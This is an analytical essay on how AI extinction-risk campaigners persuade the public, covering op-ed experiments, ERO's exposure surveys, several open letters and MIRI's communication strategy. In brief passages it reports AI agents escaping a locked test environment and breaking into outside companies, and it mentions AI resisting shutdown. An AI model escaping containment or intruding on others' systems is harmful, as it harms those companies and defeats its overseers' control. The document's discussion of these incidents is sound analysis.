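In the most favourable case, the op-ed costs $5,000 and persuades 20 percent of its 400,000 readers, which comes to about 6 cents per person persuaded. In a more cautious case, it costs $50,000 and persuades 10 percent of 200,000 readers, or $2.50 per person. The researchers settled on a range of about 50 cents to $3.

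The number of readers is the weakest part of this estimate. The researchers had circulation figures for four publications, and *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* told them what share of their readers looked at the opinion section. Nobody could tell them how many people read a particular op-ed, so they assumed one in four and called the result a back-of-the-envelope guess. They also used the share of people who agreed immediately after reading. If half of the effect fades within ten days, each lasting change of mind costs about twice as much, or roughly $1 to $6.

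That is still cheap, but the price applies to people who read the article, and the researchers gave participants the text. A newspaper reader can skip an op-ed because the title is dull or the author belongs to a party they oppose, or can read a reply printed beside it. The researchers therefore say their estimates may be an upper bound. They also describe an earlier field experiment in which other researchers had newspapers delivered to randomly chosen households in Virginia. Receiving *The Washington Post* or *The Washington Times* made little difference to people's knowledge or opinions of political events, though both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Some households may not have read the paper.

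None of the five op-eds dealt with AI. The one on climate change was the closest in subject, since it also concerned a disputed global danger, and it had the smallest effect on the public. Its author, however, was trying to make readers less worried. Most people in 2018 had also already heard a lot about climate change, whereas many readers of ERO's early articles had never heard that AI might cause extinction. The experiment doesn't show whether an unfamiliar argument would have a larger effect, because readers have no settled opinion to give up, or a smaller one, because they find it absurd.

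### ERO tests articles about AI

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults to measure how media coverage affected their views on the danger from AI. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online research. Alexia Georgiadis, who wrote up the study, divided them into ten groups of 50 and gave each group one news article or video about the danger. Before and after reading or watching it, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

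The average estimate rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. On average, 40 percent of participants named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, with a range of 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. Videos had more effect than articles. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well, which one reader of the results attributed to Hawking's reputation as a genius and another to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, a writer who also appeared in it. Participants did not become more supportive of military involvement in AI, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that publicity will start a race.

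The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again with 50 people for each of seven items. This time the items included Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and the one by Barten and Yampolskiy. The Observatory also added a question asking people to rate how worried they were from 0 to 10.

| Item | Named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Rise in average extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
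|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

ERO suggested that trusted outlets persuade people better, but some of its results don't fit that explanation. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *TIME*, compared with nearly 60 percent for Fox News, yet the Fox News video raised the average extinction estimate about as much as *The Economist* did. Of the two articles in *TIME*, one raised the estimate almost three times as much as the other. ERO published the comparison even though its own director's article came joint last on one measure.

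Groups of 50 are too small to rank articles reliably. The difference between 52 percent for *The Economist* and 48 percent for Yudkowsky is two people, and with 50 participants, a result of 48 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Averages are also unreliable, because one person who changes an estimate from 10 to 90 percent raises the group's average by 1.6 points. Five such people would raise it by eight points, more than the gap between the two *TIME* articles. ERO suspected that a few very high answers explained the large average rises for CNN and the Fox News video, because the median, or middle answer, had moved much less for both.

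The pooled results are more reliable, since a rise of nearly seven points across 500 people is unlikely to be an accident of who took part. But ERO used a pre-post design, which makes the rise hard to interpret. People who have just read that AI could end humanity may list it as a possible cause of extinction because it is fresh in mind or because the researcher obviously expects it. Coppock and colleagues could check for this with a control group and a ten-day wait, after which half of the effect had disappeared. ERO asked its second set of questions immediately and did not check later whether the effect had lasted.

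The samples also differed from the public. One reader of the December study warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but ERO's figures come from unweighted samples. The bias probably matters because ERO found that people with a bachelor's degree changed their views more than others, so a sample with too many graduates would exaggerate the effect on the whole population.

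The studies show that people who read or watch these items to the end generally understand the message and say they are more worried. This was useful to learn because some advocates had feared that readers would laugh. The results show less about how Yudkowsky's article affected the wider public, because ERO's participants received the whole argument, while many other people will have encountered it only through a headline about air strikes or nuclear war.

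In his November 2024 funding appeal, Barten told donors that 34 to 50 percent of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading ERO's articles, and that about half of this effect lasted. The percentages again came from groups of 50, and if he used the measure from the earlier studies, they include people who had already named AI and only ranked it higher. Georgiadis had taken the estimate that about half the effect lasted from earlier research, and ERO's exposure studies had not measured how long it lasted.

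### Newer experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested an objection that critics such as Roel Dobbe had raised in the Dutch debate, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the damage AI does now. As their title indicates, they found no such distraction. This helps advocates, but the critics were also worried about politicians' time and newspaper space, which are limited even if readers can care about both dangers.

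*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on how messages with different emotional appeals affected 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see AI as risky. Convincing them that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it. On this evidence, Barten's treaty article, which spent most of its length on a remedy, was better designed than his first article in *TIME*, which left its modest requests to the last two paragraphs. Nobody has compared the two articles directly.

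Wilson ran a pilot study with a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These results resemble ERO's and fit the general pattern that a short article can change readers' views. They do not show whether the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on existential risk has failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They come from communications groups, so they have a professional interest in recommending a different message, but these reading experiments cannot rule out their claim because none of them measured mobilisation.

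### From circulation to readers

The Existential Risk Observatory's first two Dutch op-eds appeared in newspapers with a combined claimed readership of about 1.2 million, including about 540,000 in print. The organization said that, according to research, an op-ed changes the opinion of 15 to 20 percent of its readers, and about half of these changes last. It concluded that it had found an effective way to raise awareness at scale.

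The newspaper's 1.2 million readers include people who buy it for the football and people who look at one online story, so many of them probably didn't read the op-ed. Nobody measured how many did. Assuming that one in ten of the 540,000 print readers read it, it reached 54,000 people. If 15 percent of them changed their minds, that would be about 8,000 people, and if half of those changes lasted, about 4,000 would still hold the new opinion later. If all 1.2 million had read it, the same rates would give 180,000 and 90,000.

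The assumption matters a great deal, because Coppock and colleagues' more generous guess of one reader in four would give about 10,000 lasting changes from the print editions. The 15 percent is probably too high as well, because it comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study and were shown the article. It also concerns opinions on subjects such as railways and taxes, and may not apply to AI at all.

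ERO put the number of Dutch people between 20 and 65 at about ten million, so 4,000 would be 0.04 percent of them, far too few to show up in a national poll. For the United States, Coppock and colleagues estimate that about 0.2 percent of adults read even a very successful op-ed, and that if a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. They think this explains how op-eds can persuade individual readers while public opinion changes little from year to year.

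An op-ed with few readers can still matter if the right people are among them, as ERO came to believe in the Netherlands. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research claiming that American lawmakers routinely send op-eds to colleagues they want to persuade. In their own experiment, op-eds also changed the views of journalists, congressional staff and similar readers, though less than they changed the public's.

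## Academic endorsements and signed statements

ERO paired campaigners with academics in the Netherlands partly because opinion editors who have never heard of a campaign group have usually heard of the university where its academic co-author teaches. Larger groups have applied the same idea by collecting hundreds or thousands of signatures under a short text. Four of these texts made international news between March 2023 and July 2026.

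### What a famous name does

An editor can more easily justify covering a warning from a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, than the same warning from an unknown charity. A recognised name also helps readers, since few can check an argument about machine learning and most must judge it partly by who makes it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) served both editors and readers by giving the credentials of people who had signed the group's one-sentence warning. The signatories included the two most cited computer scientists in the world and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

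Endorsements also affect other scientists. Caviola and colleagues had found in their experiments that people were more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster when others had already spoken. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a similar reason for publishing it. Experts can find it difficult to voice their worst fears about AI, it says, and the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many share them. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. A researcher who worries in private may think few colleagues agree, and a public list corrects the mistake. Employees of Google and OpenAI made the same point in a letter about military AI, writing that the government's attempt to divide their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees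 sign open letter*.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called its statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, was the best-known convert. He had left Google before the statement appeared so that he could speak more freely.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Yudkowsky found far too mild, calls for a public and verifiable six-month pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not stop quickly. It also asks for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

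Its reasons are just as varied, including propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It does not use the word "extinction". People with different worries could therefore sign it, as long as they accepted the pause.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits before writing its open letter calling for a pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the other signatories saw the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch in late March 2023, naming Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first. Within days, FLI claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed.

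The long list of signatures also embarrassed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at the launch. Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Some of the real signatories then qualified their support. FLI tightened its checks on signatures and vouched for the names at the top. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the *FLI Open Letters* page later listed 31,810.

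The letter also drew on the authority of researchers who had not endorsed it. Its first footnote cites a paper by the computational linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues. Two months later, when CAIS published its own warning, Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harm companies do in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

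### Twenty-two words

CAIS released its statement on 30 May 2023. The full text reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It does not call for a law, pause or treaty.

Hendrycks told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that he kept the statement short because a menu of thirty possible interventions "dilutes the message", and because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong or what to do about it. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that CAIS first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, which was practical for a list of about 350 people and avoided the trouble FLI had had.

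Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 22-word CAIS statement. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, remarked that the new statement was hardly more nuanced but no longer called for a pause. Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time, nor did anyone from Meta, as CAIS pointed out in its press release.

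Journalists could print the whole CAIS statement, and Rishi Sunak could read it out in a speech five months later, but publicity and news coverage shifted its meaning slightly. The signatories had agreed that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority alongside nuclear war. The headline on CAIS's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's opening sentence called it a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. A scientist who thinks extinction is very unlikely, but bad enough to need government attention, could sign the statement and still reject those comparisons.

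Columbia Journalism Review (2023) reminded reporters that the warning was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Readers could tell from the signatures that Altman and Hinton were both worried, but not whether they would support the same law.

### A prince, a rapper and Steve Bannon

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to a firm demand with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The statement says the ban should last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Extinction appears only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list that begins with people becoming economically obsolete. The same paragraph says the statement aims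 to create common knowledge of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, an idea FLI borrowed from CAIS along with the short format.

This time the Future of Life Institute sought signatures from well beyond science. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the rapper will.i.am, and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. In its newsletter, the institute also named the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatures passed 50,000 within weeks and later reached 71,390.

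Prince Harry is not an expert on machine learning, but editors can see from his name that the story will interest people who skip the technology pages. Seeing Bannon's and Rice's names together suggests to politicians that they could support the idea without joining the other side. The celebrities dominated the headlines. The Associated Press reported the launch under the headline *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), and *Fortune* illustrated the story with a photograph of the couple at a mental-health gala. The two most cited scientists alive had also signed, but neither was named in the headline. Similarly, in 2014, newspapers turned an article by four scientists into a story about Stephen Hawking.

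*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, shifted the focus from endorsements by famous individuals to endorsements by membership organisations. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI. A teachers' union's endorsement doesn't strengthen the scientific case, but it gives politicians reasons to listen that a professor's endorsement cannot.

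### The companies' own staff

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, and only people who work at companies building the most advanced AI could sign it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later.

The letter starts from the companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world currently has no way to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories therefore asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

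The timing helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger TheZvi, reviews who signed the letter. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a vice-president for safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The obvious gap was xAI, Musk's AI company, now owned by SpaceX. The organisers knew the value of a recognisable name, so they listed one OpenAI employee, who had signed with his real name, as "roon", the name under which he has a large online following.

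Andrew Trask, whose count TheZvi reproduced, compared the first evening's signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because the totals include salespeople and lawyers, and TheZvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. Most employees had not signed, whether because they disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw the letter.

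The people who signed wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Both could honestly sign because each thought it useful to have the option of slowing down.

News outlets had trouble distinguishing a call for tools that could slow AI down from a call to slow it down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly explained that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) instead said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up.

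### The price of a firm demand

| Text | What it asks for | Extinction named? | Signatures at or near launch | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems above GPT-4 for at least six months | No | More than 1,100 | None |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | Yes | More than 350 | All three |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | In the introduction only | Hundreds of public figures | None |
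| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Prepare tools that could slow AI down later | No | 1,134 | Amodei |

Firmer demands did not reduce the total number of signatures. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement, which both ask AI developers to stop some of their work, have by far the most signatures, mainly because anybody could sign online. But the people who would have had to stop did not sign them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which required nothing of them, and a large part of the industry signed again only when the request was for future tools.

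Nate Soares thinks organisers concede too much to get such signatories. He called "Pacing the Frontier" decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to experts disagreeing over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing. The authorities would close the bridge at once, he argued, and its engineers would look absurd if they began by promising better commutes. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because readers could take it to mean AI agents that break into other companies, while some signatories meant the end of humanity.

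TheZvi agreed that the letter was milder than the danger he saw and that its ambiguity was deliberate, but he thought the compromise was a good one. He believed that stronger wording would have lost signatures and that only weaker wording would have gained more. Nobody can check this without knowing who turned down an earlier draft. The four texts are also a poor test of whether stronger wording generally loses signatures. They appeared over more than three years, and a hacking incident that frightened the industry helped the last one, so the same strong wording might have done better in July 2026 than in 2023.

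### What other AI researchers worry about

A list of signatories shows how many people agreed, but not how many refused or were never asked. In April 2026 Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* on a survey in which only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their chief worry, which seemed to show how unusual the signatories were. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* presented the respondents as "the people actually building the systems", though 77 percent of them worked at universities or research organisations.

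The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently put AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer.

The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9 percent and misinformation at 8.8 percent. Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent, behind bias at 4.5 percent and privacy at 4.0 percent. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at another 4.0 percent, although most campaigners expect extinction to happen through losing control of AI. Together the two categories make up at most 7.4 percent of answers, and adding superintelligent or sentient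 AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12 percent. That count is generous, since some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on how the researchers defined their categories.

A different survey seems to show the opposite. In 2023 another team asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The typical answer was 5 percent, which newspapers reported as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy had cited an earlier survey from the same series.

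Both results can be true of the same person. A researcher might give extinction a 5 percent chance, which is high for an outcome that severe, and think a flood of false information almost certain. Asked for her one greatest worry, she may well write "misinformation" and be counted among the 97 percent. The open question measures something close to salience and allows only one worry. The probability question has the opposite fault, because it raises extinction with people who may never have thought about it and then requires a number.

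O'Donovan and colleagues say the probability survey treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty, and they point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm. Katja Grace, who runs the series, told TIME that without surveys people would be more wrong about what AI researchers think, because they would listen to "the loudest five" on Twitter. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

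The 7.6 percent response rate for their own survey includes people who started it and gave up, and the analysis used answers from only about 4.3 percent of those invited. The answers date from June and July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The 3 percent figure was almost two years old when *Nature* reported it, and nobody knows how the same people would have answered after the break-ins of July 2026.

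*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, one of the team's summaries for Responsible AI UK, goes further than the data, because a person can be concerned about something that is not their greatest worry. However, the survey also found that 87 percent of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and it is hard to believe that many of them expect it to kill everyone.

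Safety advocates often reply that experts who are not worried have not studied the argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Those who knew the safety literature were more worried, either because the literature is convincing or because people who are already worried read it. The survey does not show which, and its sample was small.

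Campaigners should avoid overstating what a list of signatories shows. O'Donovan and colleagues found about 165,000 people who had recently published AI papers, so CAIS could have gathered its 350 names from about 0.2 percent of them. The statement shows that some of the most accomplished people in the field take extinction risk seriously. CAIS claimed more than this when it presented its signatories as a coalition "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems.

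### Danger as a sales pitch

Company heads had a commercial motive for signing the CAIS statement that professors lacked. The day it came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested that it was hype. Meyer thought the one-sentence statement appealed to executives in large part because it demanded no policy, so it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

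In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, published in *Fortune* after a new wave of warnings, Serazio (2026) develops the argument that such warnings help sell AI. Serazio, who studies media and advertising at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and argues that investors will pay that only for an extraordinarily powerful product. In his view, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation, and if it can do that, "it can surely handle some work emails". He also notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment arrived after the warnings of March 2023.

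The usual answer is that the signatories are sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he signed the letter because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives because the alternative would frighten them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, also insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. But sincerity does not refute Serazio, who says that the risks may be real and that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

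Serazio's evidence that the warnings influence buyers is weaker. Investment soared after 2023, but it would also have soared if investors had ignored the warnings and looked at the products. If fear sold AI, one would expect advertisers to use it, but Serazio found themes of efficiency and empowerment in the more than seventy television commercials he studied. He could answer that the commercials are aimed at customers and the warnings at investors, but that claim would need evidence from investors.

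Many signatories also have nothing to sell. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio and Russell work at universities. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the CAIS statement at some risk of drawing attention away from the climate. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped the world might deal with one of these problems in time. The argument that the warnings are a sales pitch therefore applies much better to Altman's signature than to Hinton's. Putting both names at the top of a press release gets more coverage but also makes it easier for sceptics to dismiss the whole list.

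A company's sacrifices are a better guide to its motives than the statements it signs. The industry looked bad by that test in 2023, when its leaders endorsed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk and kept racing to develop AI. Altman's claim that the July 2026 break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause training counts for more, because a pause costs money and doesn't impress customers.

### Whether anything changed

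The laboratories kept developing AI despite the signed statements. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the pause letter. An article in Deseret News (2026) about "Pacing the Frontier" said that none of the earlier appeals had "made the slightest difference".

The Future of Life Institute disagreed. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it wrote that the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk, and listed later developments, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These also followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the list doesn't show that the letter caused them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was much gloomier in the same press release. He saw plenty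 of talk and photo opportunities, but no new laws.

Two effects are easier to trace. FLI said that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, had used the letter to press its member states to adopt AI ethics principles faster. Sunak is on record using the CAIS sentence. In both cases officials repeated or cited a text, which is a weaker effect than a new law.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI and a signatory of the pause letter, said he had supported it for a smaller aim than a pause, which was to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. He found the results "mindblowing". By that standard the letter worked, even though nobody paused. Readers who took its call for companies to pause "immediately" literally would conclude that it had failed.

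A tenured professor risks little by signing, but an employee who criticises the race their employer is in could risk a good deal, which should make the employee's signature more informative. In July 2026 that risk was smaller than it looked at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies publicly backed the letter. It was probably greater at Meta and Google DeepMind, where far fewer people signed.

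## Media strategists and the choice of message

The organisers of the open letters needed wording that hundreds of people would sign. A group that speaks only for itself is freer to choose its message. It can tell people that AI may kill them, or it can talk first about their jobs and children and mention extinction later, if at all. Campaigners have spent millions of dollars on both kinds of message and still disagree about which works better.

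### What a strategist decides

A strategist first has to get the group to agree on its goal, because most other decisions depend on it. A charity that wants a ministry to fund research needs to reach a few officials and the newspapers they read, while one that wants a treaty will probably need to reach voters too. The strategist then looks for a speaker the audience trusts, an outlet it follows, and a moment when AI is already in the news. The hardest decision is often how blunt to be. ERO's founder wanted to be as explicit as possible, but he let his freelance strategist set the limits.

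Brendan and Randan Steinhauser are a married couple who work in Republican politics. He helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and ran a Senate campaign for John Cornyn, and she has worked on campaigns in more than 30 states. They started by choosing an audience, and are trying to bring Republicans, parents and religious leaders into the fight against an AI catastrophe. Shapira interviewed them about this in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* With a Republican in the White House, these groups can reach politicians who might ignore a computer scientist from Berkeley. Randan Steinhauser said Republicans often tell them that China will build the technology if America doesn't, so anyone speaking to this audience needs to answer that first.

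Brendan Steinhauser also thinks that technology companies cannot win the argument by spending money, because Americans don't trust them. Survey figures from Trippenbach and colleagues partly support this. Across five countries, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. However, a third of the public is still a large audience for a company with money to spend.

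Activist groups have many speakers and cannot check every sentence, so it helps to put their messaging choices in writing. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* bans rumours, which could damage the group's credibility, and lists the arguments it wants to spread. Two of them are that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, since nobody knows how to control it, and that deepfakes, job losses and surveillance will get worse as AI improves. The second argument lets PauseAI talk about familiar harms without dropping its larger warning. ControlAI is more direct. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the claim that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This treats the two risks as equal, as headline writers did when they reported the CAIS statement.

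### MIRI refuses to soften the claim

MIRI explained its choices in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. It had just moved its main effort from technical alignment research to policy and public communication, and it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It still thought humanity should eventually build superintelligence, once people knew how to do so safely. In the meantime, it made a smaller request for governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the procedures they would need if they later decided to stop.

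MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Politicians normally compromise to reach agreement, and MIRI feared they would weaken a law meant to prevent extinction until it no longer did so. It thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Because some of them could not judge the technical argument, MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people with experience in national security. It wanted the public to call for regulation because elected politicians notice such calls. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to, but it wanted to keep debating with technical readers because only they could hold it to a high standard.

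Several people had told MIRI's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, to be more diplomatic and save the group's credibility for when it mattered. The manager declined, mainly because MIRI was asking for something so drastic that only the full message could justify it. Plenty of organisations already made the cautious case, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker version in public, so there was room for someone to be candid. The manager also thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. The manager accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

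The point about the size of the request is the strongest. A voter who hears only that AI threatens office jobs has no reason to support a worldwide halt, and would sensibly ask for retraining instead. MIRI offered less support for its claim about weary audiences, a common belief among people who dislike political messaging. The point about an empty space depends on what everyone else is doing, and it was stronger in 2024 than in 2026, when the first sentence of ControlAI's home page included the word "extinction".

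Readers of MIRI's strategy mostly argued about whether its message was true. One liked the honesty but put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20 percent, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent. He complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made no new predictions that anyone could test before extinction. Another reader answered that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third pointed out that the same scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Testable predictions matter to a group that relies on a reputation for candor, because people who can't follow its argument will judge it by whether its earlier warnings come true. By late 2026 MIRI could cite AI agents that had escaped a test and broken into another company, but its critics could still ask where it had predicted anything so specific.

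### Rock and wave

MIRI divides what it publishes into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as a book, a website or a long article, should stay useful for years. Wave content reacts to the news and stays relevant for about as long as the news does. Most of it appears on social media or in interviews. In MIRI's model, someone hears about extinction risk on a talk show, looks it up, finds the book or website, becomes worried, and then follows MIRI online, where regular posts keep the subject in mind. MIRI acknowledged that this was standard practice in communications, but found the model useful for spotting where people dropped out.

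MIRI decided to start with written material, because it would lose talk-show viewers who looked up the subject and found nothing readable. It planned a new website for beginners, a short book for general readers, and an online reference for the complications the book would leave out. It had already tried op-eds, podcasts and interviews, and continued with all three because it found it hard to measure which worked.

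MIRI also decided against organising protests, which other groups did better, and against building demonstrations of frightening AI, because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst abilities it would be too late. It did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy already limited what MIRI could do, and it hoped to find another spokesperson. Hiring was difficult because MIRI wanted excellent writers who used only valid arguments and shared its view of the danger. It concluded that teaching a good writer about AI was easier than teaching a worried insider to write.

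### A book with the message in its title

Yudkowsky and Soares published the planned book in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the whole claim, which is useful because most people who hear of a book never open it. It also leaves a careful reporter little to distort. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had shown that journalists will pick out the most startling line, and this time he and Soares chose that line themselves and made it the title.

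The book reached *The New York Times* bestseller list. MIRI (2025) told donors that millions of people had since viewed interviews with one or both authors, and that ideas such as AI being "grown, not crafted" had increasingly entered public discussion. In a later newsletter, however, MIRI (2026) thanked its supporters for their help and said the book might not have made the list without them. It then asked them to help *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in March 2026, by buying tickets and spreading the word. MIRI considered the film as valuable as the book for alerting the public, especially if it did very well at the box office. Sales can bring a book or film more coverage regardless of who is buying, but they are weaker evidence of public interest when the buyers are the campaign's own supporters.

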